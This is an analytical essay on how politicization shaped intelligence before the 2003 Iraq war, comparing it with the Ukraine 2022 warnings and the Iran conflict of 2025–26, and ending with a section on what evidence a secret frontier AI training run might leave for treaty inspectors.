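An official can demand a particular answer from analysts, or he can show them which answers he likes and let them work out the rest. Joshua Rovner, who studies relations between spies and politicians, calls the first direct politicization and the second indirect. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), he argues that the indirect kind began in the summer of 2002, when officials who had tolerated disagreement about Iraq started asking the same questions repeatedly. The estimates became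 more alarming and lost most of their caveats.

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he writes that analysts "felt a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction" and that the wish to bend with it can be unconscious. At a Council on Foreign Relations event of the same name, he complained that the inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and the analysts said no. He thought the real influence came in other ways, such as drafts that suited the policy getting through review more easily than drafts that did not.

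A made-up example shows why the inquiries could have missed this. Suppose honest analysts write 50 alarming drafts and 50 reassuring ones, and managers pass 90 per cent of the alarming drafts but only 40 per cent of the reassuring ones. The government then receives 45 alarming papers and 20 reassuring ones, so 69 per cent of what it reads is alarming. If an inquiry asks the analysts whether they changed a judgement under pressure, they can all truthfully say no.

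Something like this happened at the CIA's WINPAC, where analysts told the commission that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. The commission blamed bad management and a natural drift towards agreement. It cited a staff survey from April 2004 in which 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, against 23 per cent across the CIA's analytic branch. Pillar thinks the managers wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers unwelcome papers. Both explanations fit the facts, and Pillar says the commission never asked the managers why they did it.

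Pillar has an interest in how the blame falls because he was in charge of the CIA's October 2002 white paper, which lost many of its caveats. He also claims less than people often suppose. He told the commission about the "zeitgeist" around Iraq, but said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion on the evidence they had. He later said that without the pressure, the wording and emphasis would have been different but the basic judgements about weapons would have been the same. This is quite close to Jervis's view.

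The evidence of pressure is strongest for the last few months before the invasion. Inspectors were back in Iraq and sending home the first new information in four years, but neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their conclusions. Rovner thinks publication had made it too hard for them to change their minds, because they would have had to admit publicly that they had been wrong. Jervis suspects people stopped looking hard at the evidence once they saw the war was coming.

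The CIA's handling of Naji Sabri, an Iraqi foreign minister whom French intelligence had recruited, suggests the mood at the agency. According to Rovner, Sabri reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile germ plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. When one of Tyler Drumheller's officers wanted to discuss this at headquarters, someone told him that it was no longer about intelligence: "It's about regime change." But accounts of what Sabri said differ, and Jervis reports that senior officials took it as strong confirmation that the weapons existed.

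### The Downing Street memo

The document that people quote most often as proof of pressure is the British record of a meeting Blair held on 23 July 2002. PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005) prints it in full. Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, had just been to Washington. He reported that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by military action, "justified by the conjunction of terrorism and WMD", and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

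Jervis reads the second remark as a reference to the supposed link with al-Qaeda. British and American intelligence agreed almost completely about the weapons, so Dearlove could hardly have thought that the Americans were faking that part. This is a reasonable guess, but the memo does not settle it, because the sentence before the remark mentions both subjects. The remark is also one visitor's impression, as summarized by somebody else.

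Elsewhere in the memo, Straw said that the case was thin and that Saddam's WMD capability was less than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran. He also thought it clear that Bush had made up his mind. Yet those at the meeting worried about what would happen if Saddam used WMD on the first day of the war, or fired them at Kuwait or Israel. They would not have needed to plan for that if they had thought the weapons were a hoax. So Washington probably wanted war before the evidence was ready, but the British at least believed the weapons existed.

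In a National Security Archive analysis, John Prados argues that the publicity came first and the intelligence analysis then conformed to it. He points to a July 2002 draft of the CIA's white paper, which predates the estimate. He may be right about the hardened wording, but by July 2002 Curveball's reports and the CIA's theory about the tubes were both more than a year old.

### What officials added

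The 2004 Senate inquiry put off the question of how politicians had used the intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence answered it in its *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008), which compared five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, along with other statements, with what the agencies had written before the invasion. The committee did not count a statement against an official merely because the intelligence behind it later proved wrong.

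According to Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee reached 16 conclusions. It found that the intelligence supported many of the general statements about weapons, including the statement that Iraq had them, though officials often sounded surer than the agencies. The worst failures concerned terrorism. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, his speech presenting the report as the committee's chairman, listed the main ones:

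- Bush and Powell suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in using weapons. The intelligence did not support this.
- Bush and Cheney indicated that Saddam was prepared to give WMD to terrorists for attacks on the United States. The intelligence contradicted this.
- Cheney repeatedly claimed that Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The agencies had not confirmed it.
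- Before the October estimate, Bush and Cheney spoke about Iraq's chemical weapons production without the agencies' doubts about whether any was going on.
- The secretary of defense said that Iraq had WMD facilities too deep underground for conventional bombs to reach. The available intelligence did not substantiate this.

Pillar called the supposed alliance with al-Qaeda "a manufactured issue". Part of the case for the alliance came from the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith, which produced its own analysis of the relationship and presented it to senior officials. In 2007 the Defense Department's inspector general called this inappropriate, though not illegal.

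The committee approved its report by 10 votes to 5. Four Republicans complained that the majority had refused to review similar statements by the Clinton administration and had not let the officials respond. The committee did not judge why officials had made their statements. One of its aides told the Los Angeles Times, in *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, that it is "inherently problematic" to try to work out what policymakers were thinking. Rockefeller went further in his own speech and accused the administration of manipulation.

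So the report proves that the threat was inflated, but not that anyone lied. Jervis adds that politicians who distort intelligence in public do so partly because the agencies have refused to give them what they want. The exaggerations about al-Qaeda are therefore good evidence both that politicians distorted the intelligence and that analysts resisted pressure to do the same.

Some of the inflation in how the case was presented was certainly deliberate. Rovner quotes Daniel Pruce, who worked in Blair's communications office, on the draft dossier: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better." Chilcot's inquiry found no improper influence on the text, but Pruce wanted to use the agencies' reputation to make up for the missing evidence, without asking anyone to change a judgement.

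Open debate is supposed to expose inflated threats. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann blamed its failure on the government's control over what intelligence the public saw, the deference that presidents enjoy in foreign policy, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the fear left by the September 11 attacks. Rockefeller, who saw the control of intelligence from the inside, said that officials could declassify whatever helped their case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. Good corrections did come, but Congress had voted to authorize force five months before ElBaradei told the Security Council that the Niger papers were forged.

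### An older hostility

Rovner and Jervis concentrate on the Bush years, but *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance* argues that politics had distorted American intelligence on Iraq since 1991. When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon needed a new enemy to justify its budget. "I'm running out of villains," Powell, then the country's top general, joked in 1991. He designed a force that could fight two wars like the Gulf War at once, although he admitted he would be very surprised to see another Iraq. Clinton's government kept the plan, made Iraq the leading "rogue state" and from the mid-1990s wanted Saddam gone. On this account, the political climate prevented anyone in Washington from reporting that inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme.

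Jervis notes that estimates under Clinton were fairly close to those under Bush and infers that pressure from Bush did not produce the error. But if Clinton's government was also committed to opposing Saddam, the similarity shows only that the error did not start with Bush.

The argument has limits, as its author partly concedes, because many of the records are still secret. Foreign intelligence services with no American defence budget to protect made the same mistake. Iraq had also lied for years, which was reason enough for suspicion without any influence from the Pentagon. The older hostility probably did most of its damage by making the possibility that Iraq had disarmed seem too silly to write down.

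### Fear, regime change or a show of power

Officials can sincerely believe in a threat and still go to war mainly for another reason. The historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the leading officials, argues in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) that fear was the main motive. He concludes that Bush dreaded another attack, felt responsible for preventing it and had too much faith in American power. In his account, Bush long hoped that threats would make Saddam give way, and decided on war only late. The British minutes of July 2002 are hard to square with this account, and officials interviewed years later have reason to remember being frightened rather than eager for war.

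Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give fear a mathematical form in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a study of preventive war, in which a state attacks now to stop a rival growing stronger later. They argue that if everyone could see whether a country was building a weapon, the threat of attack would deter it. When the work is easy to hide, a powerful state may attack without proof, and may hit a country that is building nothing. Much simplified, war looks worthwhile when:

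*chance that the rival is building the weapon × harm if it succeeds > cost of war*

If a government thinks the harm it fears would be twenty times that of a war, any chance of it above 5 per cent is enough to justify the war. Inspectors could then lower the government's estimate from 90 to 28 per cent without changing its decision. This explains well why the empty sites mattered so little in Washington. But one can justify almost any war with this formula by choosing the numbers, and it does not show that anybody in the White House reasoned this way.

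Pillar thinks the decision to go to war was driven by the wish to shake up the governments of the Middle East and spread more liberal politics there. He argues that belief in the weapons cannot explain the war, because most Western governments also believed Iraq had them and most observers still preferred inspections and sanctions. The comparison is good, but the September 11 attacks had not hit those other countries.

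Ahsan Butt, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), argues that the war was a performance, meant to show the world that the United States was still dominant after the September 11 attacks. In his view, defeating the Taliban was not impressive enough, so American leaders chose a better-known enemy. Butt can easily explain why they picked Iraq rather than North Korea or Iran, whose weapons work Straw considered more advanced. Debs and Monteiro can explain it too, because Iraq looked easier to invade.

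The inspections are the best test of these theories. If the administration had mainly feared the weapons, it should have been relieved, or at least curious, when ElBaradei found no nuclear programme, but it was neither. Supporters of the fear theory can correctly answer that officials did not trust the inspectors, but they would still have to explain why nobody ordered a new estimate. Most likely, Bush and Blair really believed the weapons existed, and the weapons were also the one reason for war that Congress, Parliament and the Security Council might accept.

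### Would accurate intelligence have prevented the war?

Bush and Blair both said afterwards that they would have invaded even if they had known Iraq had no such weapons, because Saddam would have tried again to get them. They had a motive to say this, since otherwise they would have had to admit that the war was unnecessary. But Jervis thinks Bush was essentially right that he would have invaded anyway. Even with the best possible analysis, intelligence analysts in 2002 could have concluded only that there was no firm evidence of weapons. They could not have promised that Saddam had given up or would never start again, and even the State Department's dissenting analysts did not claim that.

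*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, repeats a report that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice read the whole October estimate at the time. If so, they are unlikely to have made up their minds because of it.

Two of the agencies' other judgments also come close to a real test of how the government responded to accurate intelligence. The agencies told it that Iraq had no partnership with al-Qaeda and that trouble would follow an invasion, and they were broadly right about both. The government publicly contradicted them about al-Qaeda and ignored their warnings about the aftermath. Those warnings might have mattered more than anything about weapons, because a government that expected a long and bloody occupation would have had to estimate a much higher cost for the war.

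Other supporters of the war relied on the weapons claims more than Bush did. Jervis doubts that Powell, many Democrats or reluctant Labour MPs would have supported the war if they had known how little Iraq had. Britain would have found it very hard to take part. The United States could have invaded without Britain and with a narrower vote in Congress, so accurate intelligence would probably have left it with fewer allies and perhaps delayed the war, but not made the war impossible. Accurate intelligence would have had a better chance of influencing officials before September 2001, when they were still forming their view of Saddam.

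### Claim by claim

The table separates the sources who supplied the evidence, the analysts who judged it and the politicians who used it. The analysts' column is the hardest to fill in, because an analyst who leaves out an awkward fact may honestly think it irrelevant.

| Claim | Source | Analysts | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aluminium tubes were for centrifuges | Nothing fabricated; the tubes were real | Mistaken, and inflated when the CIA left the matching rocket tubes off its chart | Inflated: Powell repeated a point about tolerances that his own analysts had disputed |
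| Iraq sought uranium from Niger | Fabricated letters | Mistaken, and inflated in the estimate's "vigorously trying to procure" | Inflated: Bush used a claim that the CIA had asked his staff to drop in October |
| Iraq had mobile germ plants | Fabricated by Curveball and by the exile group's informant | Mistaken, and inflated when one main source became "multiple" and managers did not pass on the doubts | Mistaken: Powell relied on what the CIA had cleared |
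| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | No central source; gaps in old records and pictures of trucks | Mistaken, and inflated in the white paper | Inflated: Cheney's "no doubt" and Blair's "beyond doubt" |
| Iraqi drones might threaten the United States | Nothing known to be fabricated; an order for mapping software, perhaps placed in error | Mistaken, and inflated in the white paper, which omitted the Air Force's dissent | Inflated: officials sounded surer than the agencies |
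| Iraq could use WMD within 45 minutes | Unclear; a report that probably concerned battlefield munitions | Inflated: the dossier did not explain which weapons | Inflated: Blair repeated it in his foreword without explaining it either |
| Iraq was al-Qaeda's partner and might arm it | Scattered raw reports of contacts | Not the agencies' view; inflated by the Pentagon's policy office | Inflated, and further from the intelligence than any other claim here |

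## Two later tests: Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2025–26

After Iraq, governments risked believing another false accusation from intelligence agencies, or dismissing a true one because the last had been false. Several European governments made the second mistake in the winter of 2021–22, when American and British agencies warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine.

Iran is a harder case. It had uranium close to weapons grade when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, but American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not building a bomb. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time with no inspectors there to check what remained.

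### A warning that came true

By October 2021, American intelligence pointed to a "significant strategic attack" on Ukraine. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes evidence from several sources. Satellites showed Russian troops gathering near the border. Units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. American officials said they had also penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February.

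Some of this evidence was much better than pictures of tanker trucks. Russia moved medical supplies to the border, including blood, which does not keep for long and which an army on exercise needs little of. Russia might have sent blood as part of a thorough bluff, but the shipment fitted an invasion far better than a drill.

American officials were also careful not to claim more than they knew. In December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that President Vladimir Putin had not yet decided, and President Joe Biden did not say he was convinced that Russia would attack until the last week before the invasion. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted Washington could read Putin's own messages. They thought it had relied partly on intercepts from the many people who had to carry out his orders.

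The agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade, but they still made mistakes. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies it might come on 16 February. The agencies also badly overestimated how well Russia would fight. American intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall in a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022), and the government secretly pulled some of its intelligence personnel out of Ukraine.

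### Who disbelieved it, and how far Iraq was to blame

French military intelligence saw the same build-up but drew a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Intelligence from allies changed their minds only the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's BND, said in late January that Russia had not yet decided, and he was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. President Volodymyr Zelensky's government thought until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare.

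Michaels's *Caught off guard?* notes that blame is still disputed in Germany, where BND officials say policymakers ignored their warnings. Even in London, some officials were sceptical at first, according to *Blinded By Bias* (2025), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS.

Iraq had hurt the credibility of the two countries giving the warning, and Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) argues that the damage has lasted. There is some direct evidence that it mattered in 2022. An account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) describes a meeting of allies at which only Britain and the Baltic states fully accepted the American warning. France and Germany remembered how emphatic the United States had been about Iraq. Some officials also remembered that the United States had just overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would last.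 Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, also traced some of the scepticism to Iraq, in remarks reported in RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025).

But Burkhard's explanation had nothing to do with Iraq. His analysts asked what a sensible French government would do in Putin's place. They rightly expected an invasion to bring Russia heavy losses, and by August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000. The analysts were wrong to assume that Putin would weigh such losses as they did. Iraq probably made it easier and more respectable to disbelieve the warning, but France might well have done so anyway.

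A false alarm can make allies less likely to believe later warnings, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an ally thinks an invasion has a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. It believes that a foreign agency gives a warning before nine in ten real invasions, and raises a false alarm in one in ten cases where no invasion is coming. A warning from that agency multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the ally's estimate to 69 per cent. If a famous mistake has persuaded the ally that the agency's false alarm rate is four in ten, the same warning raises the estimate only to 36 per cent, even if the agency's evidence is as good as ever. A difference of that size could decide whether a government evacuates its embassy or sends weapons.

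The damage should be greatest where listeners have to take the agency's word. France could count the troops itself, but it had to trust the Americans about Putin's intentions, because that assessment depended on secret sources. The two countries disagreed about what he intended.

### What early disclosure achieved

Washington and London declassified a lot of what they knew and published it before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Unlike readers of the 2002 dossiers, the public could check some of it, because a private company was selling satellite pictures of the camps and people were posting videos of the troops.

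Publishing the intelligence did not stop Putin or persuade the main doubters in time. But Gustafson and colleagues think the early warning gave Western governments time to arm and train Ukrainian forces, and denied Russia the kind of surprise that could have destroyed much of Ukraine's army. They also think the campaign helped unite the allies once the invasion began and restored some of the reputation the agencies had lost over Iraq.

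Naming dates for the invasion was probably a mistake. Each date that passed without an attack looked like another false alarm, and Kahl later said the Americans and British had got the timing wrong before they got it right. The Estonians worded their warning more safely, saying when Russia would be ready and that an invasion would then require only a political decision.

Acting on this warning also carried fairly little risk. If the agencies had been wrong, Ukraine would have had some extra anti-tank missiles and a few officials would have been embarrassed. A government can reasonably send defensive help on evidence much too weak to justify an invasion.

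### Iran before the first strikes

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. The agencies added that pressure on him to do so had "probably built". Even the anti-war article *Iran has nuclear energy not nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes this qualification.

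Iran nevertheless had, by the IAEA's estimate, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as of 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further to 90 per cent. That last step is shorter than it sounds, because almost all the uranium-238 that must be removed is already gone at 60 per cent. Natural uranium has about 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, fewer than 5 of those 993 remain, and at 90 per cent fewer than 1.

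The Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". The agency estimated that building the bomb itself would take two to four months, according to people cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*.

According to Responsible Statecraft's *What do we actually know about Iran's nuclear program?* (2026), the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that three undeclared sites had belonged to an organised weapons programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency had no credible indications that such a programme still existed. On 12 June its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years, because Iran had not properly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board also stressed its support for the ongoing talks between Iran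 and the United States, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Just Security's *Why War?* (2025) explains that the dispute was over what Iran meant to do with its uranium. There was little disagreement about the uranium itself. Israel said that Iran had a secret plan to develop every component of a bomb, and that Iran had sped up this work after Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, thought it meant little that Khamenei had not ordered Iran to build a bomb, and compared Iran to a football team that has gone 99 yards down the field and supposedly does not intend to score.

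President Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony more bluntly, saying, "I don't care what she said." Hours before American bombers joined the attack, she said that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "within weeks". This did not really contradict what she had told the senators, because a country may be able to build a bomb quickly without having decided to.

The bombing seems to have disabled Iran's two working enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow. It probably did not destroy the uranium, most of which is thought to lie in deep tunnels at Isfahan. The inspectors had left by July. Responsible Statecraft reported that the IAEA withdrew them for their safety, while the New York Times reported that Iran expelled them.

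### The reasons for the war of 2026

In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, Trump accused Iran of pursuing nuclear weapons again. Time reported that he offered no evidence, and Iran called the charge a "big lie". Four days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and would soon have missiles that could reach America.

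Over the next few days his officials gave other reasons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said Iran was building conventional missiles and drones as a shield for its nuclear ambitions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel had been about to strike anyway, that Iran would have hit back at American forces, and that striking first would save lives. Trump had begun by inviting Iranians to take over their government, but Hegseth soon said this was not a "so-called regime change war".

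Rafael Grossi, who leads the IAEA, gave a different assessment on 2 March. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". The next day, he was asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb and said no.

Grossi could report that he saw no weapons programme, but this did not clear Iran, because he was seeing far less than ElBaradei had in 2003. His agency had no access to any of the country's four declared enrichment plants. It could not establish where the enriched uranium was, how much was left or whether enrichment had stopped.

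The evidence for a sudden emergency was thin:

- After the 2025 strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need four to eight months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, up from less than a week.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States by 2035 if it decided to build one.
- Pentagon officials told Congress that they had no intelligence that Iran planned to attack American forces first.
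- In the first three days, the attackers carried out more than a thousand airstrikes but left the main nuclear sites largely alone.

Arms control experts also found little evidence that Iran was rebuilding its damaged plants, according to FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026). Trump still said on 1 April that Iran had been "right at the doorstep" of a bomb, a claim FactCheck.org disputed in *FactChecking Trump's Prime-Time Address on Iran* (2026).

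Diplomacy was also still under way. At talks in Geneva on 26 February, Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching uranium for some years, accept broad inspections and not stockpile enriched uranium. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was "within our reach", and the two sides had scheduled technical meetings for the following week. American officials said afterwards that Iran had not been serious. Iran's later plan did ask for more enrichment than it plausibly needed, but that was a reason to bargain over the amount. An Israeli defence official told Reuters that the attackers had planned the operation for months and set its date weeks ahead.

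### The case for not waiting

The defenders have better arguments than the White House's shifting explanations suggest, including the three in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a post on the military law blog Lawfire.

The first argument is that the war had already begun. Iran-backed militias killed 603 American troops in Iraq, by the Pentagon's count, and similar groups attacked American forces more than 170 times in 2023 and 2024. On this view, a country already fighting in self-defence need not show a new imminent threat before each strike.

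The second is anticipatory self-defence, the right to strike before an enemy does. The traditional test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over Britain's 1837 attack on the steamer Caroline. It requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". Many lawyers now prefer to ask whether the defender is about to lose its last good chance to act. Rubio argued that within 12 to 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it doing what it liked. Its air defences were also unusually weak after the 2025 war.

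The third is humanitarian, because Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. The post concedes that most legal commentators thought the main precedent, NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, was unlawful.

The second argument is the most important, because it would apply to almost any weapon that a country can finish quickly and in secret. Waiting for proof is safe only if:

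*time to finish the weapon > time to notice the decision + time to stop it*

If Iran needed two to four months to finish a bomb, and other countries needed longer than that to notice and react, then waiting for perfect proof could mean waiting until Iran tested a nuclear weapon. Ratcliffe made the same argument with his football comparison, and it deserved to be taken seriously in June 2025.

The case for attacking was weaker in February 2026. The earlier strikes had wrecked the plants, so Iran would have needed much longer to build a bomb. They had also led to the loss of the inspectors who might have noticed an attempt to build one, so detecting it would have taken longer too. The obvious remedy was to get the inspectors back, and Iran was discussing inspections two days before the attack.

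The "last chance" test also partly measures the attacker's opportunity, a flaw that more facts about Iran cannot fix. A former American intelligence official said before the war that this was "the sweet spot", because the Iranian regime was weak and its missile force would grow. That may have been good military advice, but being temporarily vulnerable to attack does not make a country an imminent threat. By the same reasoning, the approaching hot season would have counted as a legal argument for invading Iraq in March 2003.

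The first argument resembles the revival argument that Lord Goldsmith used for Iraq. Both rely on an old right to use force, so nobody has to prove a new danger. If the conflict began with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, as some defenders say, it is hard to see what would have ended it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the strikes broke international law. Tess Bridgeman, a former lawyer on the National Security Council, told the Inquirer that having weapons "is not the same thing as presenting an imminent threat".

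### Germs, gas and a "dirty bomb"

In November 2026, with the conflict unresolved, CNN reported a new accusation, that Iran might be planning to set off a dirty bomb in Washington. Such a bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. *What Iran Needs to Build a 'Dirty Bomb' and Use It* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that CNN cited seven unnamed officials and other sources, who also mentioned possible chemical attacks on American troops. Trump said he took the report very seriously, but the White House said there were "no credible threats to the homeland".

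Asked about the report on Fox News, Trump added his own claim that there were indications Iran was "looking at gases, looking at bio", because the United States had shut it out of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump says US will 'see what happens' in conflict with Iran* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Khatib's *Trump Warns Tehran After 'Indications of Chemical Weapons'* (2026) connects the remark to Israeli intelligence reports.

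Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, responded by comparing the claims to those made about Iraq. He accused Washington of following "the same fraudulent script" and recalled the small vial that Powell held up in the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*.

The comparison suits this accusation better than the nuclear one because nobody has published any measured quantities, and Iran's known capacity is mostly dual-use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes American reports that mention a plant for making medical botulinum toxin and military-linked research on molecules that regulate the body. Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in defence against biological weapons, called the subject "incredibly vague" in an Al Jazeera article reprinted as Dominican Republic Post's *Trump claims Iran is developing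 bioweapons* (2026). He said that any country with Iran's laboratories could make enough for a single local attack, and that decades of argument had not settled whether Iran has had a programme.

Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, another expert in the same article, would not be surprised if Iran turned to chemical weapons after losing so much of its nuclear programme. This is a sensible guess about motive, but analysts went wrong about Iraq by relying on guesses like it when they had little other evidence.

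On the other hand, Trump's officials have not added to the alarm, whereas Cheney and Powell did in 2002. Rubio said there was no "imminent threat", and the homeland security secretary agreed. Baghaei's reply is also limited, because the Iraq failure is a good reason to demand evidence from Washington but does not show what is in Iran's laboratories. The IAEA could not settle that question even with full access, because it inspects only for nuclear work.

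Washington and Tehran had been negotiating quietly earlier that month, Salem reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). On 22 November, Trump said he was inclined to strike Iran after the New Year if there was no deal, according to Webindia123's *Trump says inclined to resume war on Iran if no deal reached* (2026).

### Where Iran resembles Iraq and where it does not

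| | Iraq, March 2003 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material | No stockpiles; a few old munitions | About 440 kg of near-weapons-grade uranium, last estimated in June 2025 |
| US agencies | Highly confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Had judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon |
| Inspectors | In the country and asking for more months | No access to any declared enrichment plant |
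| Security Council | One resolution, and a failed attempt at a second | Little effort to win approval |
| Congress | Had authorised force | Had not authorised force |
| Peaceful alternative | Inspections under way | Talks under way |

The Iran case most resembles Iraq in how leaders used the evidence. In both cases, leaders said the danger was nearer than the people who knew most about it could support, gave several reasons for war, and attacked while a peaceful process was still making some progress. In the terms used for Iraq, the Iranian nuclear emergency looks inflated rather than fabricated.

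The biggest difference from Iraq is the uranium. Almost all of Iraq's missing anthrax was long gone, but inspectors had monitored Iran's uranium until the bombing started. Uranium decays too slowly to matter here, so most of Iran's almost certainly still exists.

The agencies' role was different too. Their errors in 2002 gave politicians much of the case for war, whereas in 2025 they gave Trump a more cautious judgement and he went ahead anyway. Better analysis is therefore only a partial safeguard, because a president can overrule the agencies even when they are right.

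With Iran, the Security Council became involved after the war had begun. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the IAEA's board demanded access in June 2026 but did not refer Iran to the Council. The board made the referral in September, more than six months after the war began. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

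Iran still refuses routine inspections, arguing that they are "materially impracticable" under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The excuse is convenient, but inspectors cannot easily work at sites that may be bombed. In Iraq, the invaders could search the country afterwards and discover their mistake. Nobody has been able to search Iran in the same way, and in September 2026 the IAEA's best figure for the uranium was still the one from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

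## What evidence of a secret AI training run would look like

Inspectors in Iran know how much uranium they have lost track of, because they once weighed it. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit AI would have less information. Suppose that the United States, China and other countries agree to stop frontier training runs, which produce AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones, and two years later one of them accuses a rival of carrying out such a run in secret.

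No treaty restricts AI training, but researchers have worked out how countries might check compliance with one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work into confirming that known data centres do only what their owners declare and making sure that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. Access makes the first task easier, but the second resembles the problem in Iraq, where inspectors could not rule out an undiscovered site, however many visits they made.

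### What an accuser could observe

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips working for months, with electricity and cooling to match. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI work looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint. It cites the Butler review of 2004 for the methods that agencies used to find those programmes.

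A sign is strong if a cheating state would show it much more often than an honest one. On that test, most of the available signs are better evidence of what a state could do than of what it is doing:

| Sign | What it might reveal | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing a state can do | Ordinary AI services, or smuggling to get round export controls | Good for capacity, weak for a forbidden run |
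| Power and cooling | The size of a site | Every large data centre needs both | Fair for size, weak for purpose |
| Satellite images | New halls, substations and generators | Lawful construction | Good for big new sites, poor for small or buried ones |
| Intercepted messages | An order to start a run or hide one | Permitted work, loose talk or a planted message | Strong if genuine, specific and quoted in full |
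| A defector | Places, names and records | A story invented for money or asylum | Anything from worthless to decisive, depending on what others can check |
| A released model's abilities | A jump that declared training cannot explain | Better methods or data | Fair, but late, and a cheat need not release the model |

The best evidence would be something that a secret training run needs but innocent uses of chips don't, just as the blood Russia sent to Ukraine's border was needed for an invasion but not for an exercise. Fast connections between groups of chips might qualify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that training a model across many groups of chips means moving a lot of data between them, while a finished model can answer users' questions with very little. Unregistered chips with fast links, at a site their owner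 never declared, would be hard to explain innocently. But an accuser would probably have to get inside the building to see the links.

### Data centres with lawful uses

Data centres are the obvious counterpart to Iraq's aluminium tubes, because a data centre that could train a forbidden model could also run permitted models for millions of customers.

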